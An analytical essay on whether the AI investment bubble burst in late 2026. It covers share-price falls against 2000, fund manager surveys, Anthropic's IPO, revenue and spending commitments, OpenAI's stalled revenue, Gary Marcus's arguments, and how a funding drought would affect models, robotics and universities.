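In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, a Wall Street Journal column of 22 November, Mackintosh (2026) compared how far seven technology companies had fallen from their highs by the end of 2000 with how far the same companies had fallen by late November 2026.

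| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall among the seven companies in the table was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. But the table leaves out firms that went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and most of the seven sell chips or hardware rather than AI. The wider market had fallen slightly less than in 2000. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 12%, compared with almost 15% by the end of 2000.

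Nvidia's shares then jumped more than 30% on 23 November, when its board reinstated Huang, according to Varghese's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A 30% rise would have reduced the 48% loss in the table to about 32%. Nobody learned anything about AI's capabilities that day, so share prices are a poor measure of them.

Prices fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq lost 2.37%. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributed the fall partly to doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so investors were leaving AI rather than the stock market as a whole.

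Bank of America's November survey also found fund managers less keen on technology shares. Their *net overweight* is the percentage of managers who hold more of these shares than their benchmark does, minus the percentage who hold less. It fell from 37% to 12% in a month, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% of managers considered an AI bubble the biggest risk, up from 23% in October. Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026) adds that 38% thought companies were spending too much on AI.

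In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. This prediction is weaker than it sounds, because if there were five such companies and each had an independent 13% chance of making a cut, at least one cut would be slightly more likely than not. The managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks, and only 3% predicted a recession. The dot-com crash did lead to a recession, which Mackintosh thinks helped cause a second deep fall in share prices in 2001.

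### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic went public in the middle of this fall. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share, and that seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The shares closed their first day of trading 17% above that price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026).

Even Anthropic's value is uncertain. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) put it above $2 trillion at the day's highest price of about $115, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the closing price of $97. The 19% difference in price is too small to explain the gap, so the two estimates must count the shares differently.

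Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, the lenders' right to its shares did too, and accounting rules required the company to record that increase as a cost.

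The company's future bills are a more serious concern. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. About $69.8 billion is due within a year and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bill. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year through 2030, so revenue would have to grow by about 70% just to cover them.

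Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate would be more than enough. If growth stopped, Anthropic could fund itself for a while with its $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, plus most of the money from the flotation. It could also cancel some contracts, since $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that have not yet been met or comes with a right to terminate.

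OpenAI's experience shows that growth can stop suddenly. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

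### Has the bubble burst?

Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. He reasoned that companies using similar techniques and data could not keep a technical lead, so they would compete on price and struggle to make a profit. By November 2026, he thought this had happened, but he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

His account of competition is partly right. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. But its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced the increase by only about a tenth. Anthropic also lost money partly because customers wanted more than it could supply, and it had to buy computing power at short notice and at a premium (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

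Three days after his first article, Marcus (2026) went further in *Game over, man* and said the bubble seemed to have popped. His main new reason was that Nvidia had been acting as the industry's bank. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, confirm that Nvidia invests in many companies that buy its chips. When a chipmaker invests in a customer that spends the money on chips, both can report growth even if few people outside the industry are paying for anything. Marcus expected Nvidia's interim chief executive to stop financing such deals, and he thought Anthropic's flotation would be difficult.

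The flotation broke records three days later, Nvidia took part while the interim chief was still in charge, and Huang was back within a week. These events proved Marcus's short-term expectations wrong, but they don't refute his concern about circular money, since 22% of the $119.5 billion raised came from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic or its data centres. The other 78% came from elsewhere, so circular money alone cannot explain the sale.

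A rival interpretation is that companies increased spending faster than their revenue grew, while the technology kept improving. Similarly, internet shares collapsed after 2000, but internet use kept growing every year. This interpretation fits the proofs and programming results of 2026 much better than the idea that AI has stalled. It offers investors little comfort, though, because a more capable model evidently does not guarantee more income for the company that built it. OpenAI released one to what Xinhua calls a muted response, and its revenue stayed flat.

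Marcus's financial argument is therefore stronger than his technical one. A company can go bankrupt selling a product that works, as makers of Lisp machines did. If rivals sell similar models for less, some of today's leading companies could fail while their former customers use more AI than before.

### How 2026 differs from the 1980s

Governments paid for much of the AI research of the 1980s. American federal spending on it peaked at $274 million in 1988. Anthropic's flotation raised more than 400 times as much, or well over 100 times as much after adjusting for inflation. No single official could now cut off AI funding as the British government did after the Lighthill report, but private investors can change their minds in weeks.

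Today's AI companies also have far more customers, since anyone can try a chatbot without hiring a specialist. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions and $26.3 billion from customers who pay for what they use. These customers would be unlikely to keep paying if the models were useless, but those who pay by usage can quickly cut their spending by using the product less.

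Language models work on a much wider range of tasks than expert systems did. XCON served one manufacturer, but a language model can write software for thousands of companies, and its users don't have to write rules for it. Language models are still unreliable, which limits what businesses can do with them, so Marcus may be right that some businesses have paid for more than they got.

Debt makes 2026 look more dangerous. If a start-up fails, its shareholders lose their money and the damage may end there. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre must pay its lenders on schedule, and if its main tenant can't pay the rent, the lenders may lose money too. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion, according to Deutscher, so trouble at one AI company would quickly reach others.

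When fund managers were asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the bonds of the giant cloud companies, ahead of private lending at 30%. Higher interest rates make this risk worse. In early December, the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and companies normally pay more.

Money may also move within the field instead of leaving it. Huxiu's study of 914 AI companies found that investment has tended to shift from one kind of AI company to another. Anthropic's first day of trading fits this pattern, since investors bought its shares while selling others. But such shifts would protect the field only from a failure in one part of it. Almost every kind of AI company now rents computing power from the same few suppliers, so if those suppliers stopped building, investors would have fewer safe places in AI to move their money.

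### What would slow down if the money did

A sudden end to new investment would take time to affect the leading models. Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it stopped ordering in December 2026, new capacity would mostly keep arriving until the first half of 2028. Some of its contracts also require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. If customers left, its researchers could use the idle chips it had already paid for. Staff, new buildings and speculative projects would be easier to cut than computing capacity.

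Training much larger models depends most on rising investment. Suppose that a laboratory's computing power triples every year, and that better methods triple what it gets from each chip. Together they give a ninefold gain a year, so a tenfold gain takes about 13 months. If the laboratory stopped adding chips but its methods improved at the same pace, a tenfold gain would take about 25 months. Methods would probably improve more slowly, though, because researchers need chips to test them. If methods only doubled what the laboratory got from each chip every year, a tenfold gain would take about 40 months. These rates are invented, but they show why flat spending would slow progress without stopping it.

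A long financial winter would also test whether AI could keep improving itself quickly with a fixed stock of chips. Ege Erdil doubts that it could. If he is right, such a winter could delay human-level AI by years; otherwise the delay might be small, provided that the leading laboratories could still pay for electricity.

A good deal of progress would continue on existing hardware. People are still finding out what existing models can do. Engineers could give them better tools and notes, and businesses could reorganise work around them. OpenAI's system needed only 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so mathematicians could keep working on open problems without any new data centres. Falling prices might speed up adoption, because lenders who take over a bankrupt company's data centre would want to rent it out for whatever they can get.

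Robotics has more to lose from another winter because, although robots would still benefit from better general-purpose models, someone would have to pay for hands, touch sensors and fleets of machines to collect data. Paying people to steer 10,000 robots around the clock would cost about $1.75 billion a year, probably for years before the robots brought in much revenue. Humanoid companies that depend on investors' money would be the first to cut such a project. Firms whose robots already sort packages or carry goods could keep collecting data as long as their customers kept paying. A shortage of money would therefore favour Ken Goldberg's approach of selling useful machines first, and make a long delay in human-level dexterity more likely.

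Universities might gain from a crash at first. They struggle to match companies' salaries and computing budgets, and both researchers and chips would become cheaper. Professors would also have less reason to work on fashionable topics. But companies would probably cut grants and internships, and a government short of tax revenue might cut its research budget too.

If James Hendler was right that cuts to basic research helped cause the last winter, the damage from new cuts would also take years to appear. A student who gave up on AI in 2027 would have finished a doctorate in about 2032, so companies would not notice the shortage of researchers until then. How much the shortage would hurt them depends on how much of the research AI systems are doing by then.
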